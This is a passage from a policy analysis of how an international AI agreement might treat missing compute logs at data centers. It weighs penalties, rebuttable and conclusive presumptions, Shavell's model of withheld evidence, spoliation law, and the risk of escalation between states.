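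There is a range of acceptable penalties once honest members can rebut the presumption at least 37.5% of the time. Better backups would have the same effect by making accidental losses rarer. Even with no right of rebuttal, a penalty of 80 becomes acceptable when e, the yearly chance of an accidental loss, falls to 6.25%. A conclusive presumption is workable only where accidental losses are very rare. An error budget also helps, because small losses within it no longer count towards e.

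Even if members accepted penalties above 100, these would punish a missing log more severely than a proven violation, and an innocent operator without evidence would do better to confess. This leaves a useful range of 80 to 100.

Violators may also be able to rebut the presumption. If they succeed with probability q, their average penalty for deleting records falls to (1 − q) × g, so the lowest effective penalty rises to d × P ÷ (1 − q). The table compares four rules of evidence, again with invented success rates.

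| What counts as rebuttal | Honest operators who succeed | Violators who succeed | Lowest penalty that deters deletion | Highest penalty honest members accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 80 | 50 |
| Any plausible explanation | 90% | 90% | 800 | 500 |
| Meter readings or checkpoints | 60% | 10% | 89 | 125 |
| A full rerun of every missing hour | 30% | 0% | 80 | 71 |

Only the third rule leaves a workable range. The right of rebuttal achieves nothing if violators can rebut the presumption as often as honest operators can. The strictest rule fails because too few honest operators can meet it. The parties should therefore judge each type of evidence by how much easier it is for an honest operator to produce than for a violator. They could estimate the difference by paying a team to play the violator, hide a run at a test site and then try to explain the gap in the records.

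The model leaves out forgery. If a forged log had a 50% chance of being exposed, a violator who forged one would face an average penalty of 50. Any gap penalty above 50 would then lead violators to forge logs instead of deleting them, without deterring more of them from the run. At that point, better tests for forged records would be more useful than a heavier penalty for missing ones.

It also assumes that the inspectorate can collect the penalty. Suppose a state would lose 60 by leaving the agreement. It would leave rather than accept a penalty of 90, so even if the treaty set a higher penalty, the state would lose only 60, which is less than the 80 needed.

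### Records an operator has lost and records it withholds

In *Optimal Sanctions and the Incentive to Provide Evidence to Legal Tribunals*, Shavell (1989) models a closely related problem. People decide how to act and later choose which evidence to show a tribunal, knowing what penalty will follow. The tribunal must also set a penalty for silence.

If the tribunal knows that a person has the evidence, the penalty for silence should be higher than the worst penalty the evidence could bring. Everyone then produces the evidence, so nobody incurs the penalty for silence. But if some people cannot produce the evidence, a very high penalty falls on them too, and it may discourage others from a useful activity because they fear being unable to prove their innocence. Shavell shows that an intermediate penalty is then best, even though people with very damaging evidence will stay silent and accept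 it.

Shavell's worked example concerns an activity that benefits the person who does it and harms others. The tribunal can see who takes part but not how much harm each person causes. In the example, benefits and harms are each spread evenly from 0 to 100 and are unrelated. If 10% of people can prove how much harm they caused, the best penalty for silence under Shavell's condition is 54. It rises to 74 if half can prove it, and to 97 if 90% can.

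In an AI agreement, refusing to hand over a record should therefore have harsher consequences than losing one. If the inspectorate knows that an operator has a file and the operator will not produce it, a conclusive presumption and a penalty slightly above P are reasonable. If the file may really be gone, the operator should have a chance to rebut the presumption. Surprise requests for random files would help the inspectorate tell the two cases apart. An operator that produced a checkpoint on Monday and reports it lost on Wednesday, just after a query, warrants more suspicion than one whose storage failed a year ago.

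Shavell also finds that people who produce evidence should sometimes receive a lower penalty than their harm would justify, to compensate for the risk that they might have had no evidence. An inspectorate could similarly offer fewer routine inspections to operators with complete records. One reason for stricter rules than in his example is that he treats the share of people who can produce evidence as fixed, whereas a retention duty and a second copy are meant to raise it.

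### Whether intent should matter

Courts have long disagreed about why lost evidence should count against the party that lost it. *Reconsidering Spoliation* (Adams 2012) identifies two theories. The first is consciousness of guilt, meaning that a party that destroys evidence probably knows the evidence is damaging. The second is fairness of process, since the loss puts the other side at a disadvantage. Accidental loss can be just as unfair to the other side as deliberate destruction, even though it isn't a sign of guilt.

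A substitute value fits the fairness theory. The inspectorate cannot complete its accounts without the record, so the operator bears the uncertainty whatever caused the loss. A presumption of violation relies more on the guilt theory, where intent seems more relevant. In American federal courts, for example, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to presume that a lost electronic file was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it.

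Such a test would be hard to apply between states because the accused government usually controls the documents and witnesses that could prove intent. The agreement could instead list acts that honest operators have little reason to commit, such as deleting files under a hold, switching off backups shortly before a gap in the records, or overwriting a disk's free space during an inspection. An operator that did any of these could lose the right to rebut the presumption with evidence from its own systems, and would have to rely on evidence from its customers, the grid company or sealed meters.

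A careful violator would avoid every suspicious act on the list, and might instead let an old disk fail at a convenient moment. The absence of such acts should therefore leave the ordinary presumption in place. Their absence could still reduce the separate fine for poor record-keeping, which depends more on the operator's conduct than on what the chips computed.

### Arguments for harsh and mild rules

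The main argument for a harsh rule is that an operator must never be better off deleting records than keeping them. The operator decides how many copies to keep and where, so it is in the best position to prevent a loss. People who think one hidden training run could be catastrophic also consider missing a violation far worse than accusing an innocent operator. The commentary on the draft treaty argues that nobody anywhere can be allowed to create superintelligence even once.

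But a harsh penalty deters only operators that expect to face it. A government that believed a secret model would give it a decisive advantage might expect to be beyond punishment by the time inspectors found the gap in its records. Raising an alarm quickly and pausing the training run before it finishes would do more against such a government than a heavier penalty afterwards.

Supporters of mild rules worry about false accusations. Harack and colleagues recount that Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared inspections would reveal information about his security services that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. The obstruction led to a bombing campaign in 1998, but after the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of the banned weapons. A state could likewise withhold a military data center's logs to protect an intelligence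 operation that involved no forbidden training.

An agreement can reduce this problem by setting terms for sensitive sites in advance. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at these sites. A state that accepted those terms and then refused even the automated checks would have a much weaker excuse.

Escalation is the more serious danger. The draft treaty lets a party act against another state on "credible evidence" that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. Permitted actions include cyberattacks and military strikes, but they must be necessary and proportionate, and other measures must come first except in emergencies. If an unrebutted gap in the records counted as credible evidence, a failed log store could give a rival a legal argument for an air strike. According to the commentary, explicit rules on force strengthen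 deterrence and make abuse easier to limit. That is a fair reason to include them, but the agreement should also state that a presumption from missing records can never justify force by itself.

Harsh rules can also lead states to withdraw. Under the draft treaty, a departing state has to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains open to attack if it later pursues superintelligence. States outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips. In the model, these terms raise the benefit of membership and the losses from leaving, which allows heavier penalties. But the same terms could discourage a state from joining, and a state that leaves in anger may not hand over its chips. The commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

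Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how much harm a single hidden run could do. Harack and colleagues draw on the theory of repeated games, in which rivals cooperate because each can punish the other in the next round. The faster they detect and answer a violation, the easier it is to sustain cooperation. Moderate but quick and reliable penalties could be enough if hidden training would shift the balance of power only gradually. But if one run could be decisive, rivals may have no chance to punish it afterward, and the parties would have to spend more on preventing gaps and on stopping the chips in time.

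### Repeated gaps and gaps just below the trigger

The presumption should have full force from the first large gap, and leniency for first offenders should apply only to the fine for poor record-keeping. Suppose a first gap carried a penalty of 40 and each later one a penalty of 160. An honest operator with a 10% chance of an accidental gap each year would rarely pay the higher penalty, but a violator may need only one gap. It would delete its records once and pay 40, instead of keeping them and expecting to lose 80.

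Repeated gaps are still useful evidence. If honest operators have a large gap in 10% of years and violators in 50%, gaps in three successive years are 125 times as likely from a violator (0.5^3 against 0.1^3). This holds only if the gaps are independent, so the inspectorate should count repeated failures of one storage system as one gap until the deadline for repairing it has passed. After that, another failure would show at least that the operator had ignored a known fault.

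An operator might also keep each gap just below the trigger. At the site with 100,000 H100s, a 55-hour gap would fall below the trigger and a 57-hour gap would exceed it, although the two are almost equally suspicious. To deter this, the parties could use either of two options that Baker and colleagues suggest, a partial penalty or a penalty applied with some probability. A random penalty might work in theory, but a partial one would be easier to defend, because a government would find it hard to explain at home why it had lost chip imports by chance. For example, an operator with two or more unexplained gaps within 12 months could lose part of a deposit, and the part could grow with the total presumed FLOP.

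Under a partial penalty, a small change in the figures would change the result only slightly. But an operator might be penalized for gaps too small, even combined, to have held a forbidden run. The penalty should therefore start only when the combined gaps reach a substantial share of the limit, perhaps half.

### Comparing the main designs

No single consequence for missing records deters deletion, protects honest operators and remains acceptable to rivals. The table compares the possible consequences on these three criteria, assuming that a violator has already used a gap in its records to hide a training run.

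| Design | Does deletion pay? | Effect on honest operators | Risk between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and inspections only | Often, unless other evidence survives | Light | Disputes over the meaning of each gap |
| Fixed fine for a missing record | Yes, if the model is worth more than the fine | Light and predictable | Low |
| Substitute value | Yes, if the operator's account has room | Moderate, heavy near a limit | Low, if the parties agree on the formula first |
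| Rebuttable presumption | No, if violators can seldom rebut it | Acceptable if other evidence usually survives | Depends on trust in the panel |
| Conclusive presumption | No, but forgery becomes more attractive | Severe after any large accident | High, since an accident becomes a conviction |
| Automatic pause | Yes, if the run is already over | Very costly at large sites | High, since sabotage could shut down a rival |

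The designs work better together. At the site with 100,000 H100s, gaps of up to 42 minutes could count against the error budget. A longer gap would lead to a query and a substitute value, and an inadequate answer would lead to a focused inspection. The presumption of violation would apply only to gaps long enough, alone or combined, for a forbidden run. A conclusive presumption would apply only to operators that refuse to produce records they demonstrably have. The inspectorate could order a pause if logging was still down as the gap approached 56 hours. The pause would end once logging worked again, unless there were other signs of a hidden run.

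The milder steps come first because they produce evidence for the later ones. An inspector who arrives on the second day of a gap in the records can read the meters, copy the latest checkpoint and collect the failed disk. If the first step were an accusation, the operator's lawyers might advise handing over nothing until the hearing.

The parties could not set the penalty sensibly when they signed, because nobody yet knows how often honest operators would suffer large losses of records or how often they could explain them. The trial year without penalties would provide first estimates of both rates. The agreement could fix the penalty formula at signing and add the measured rates later.
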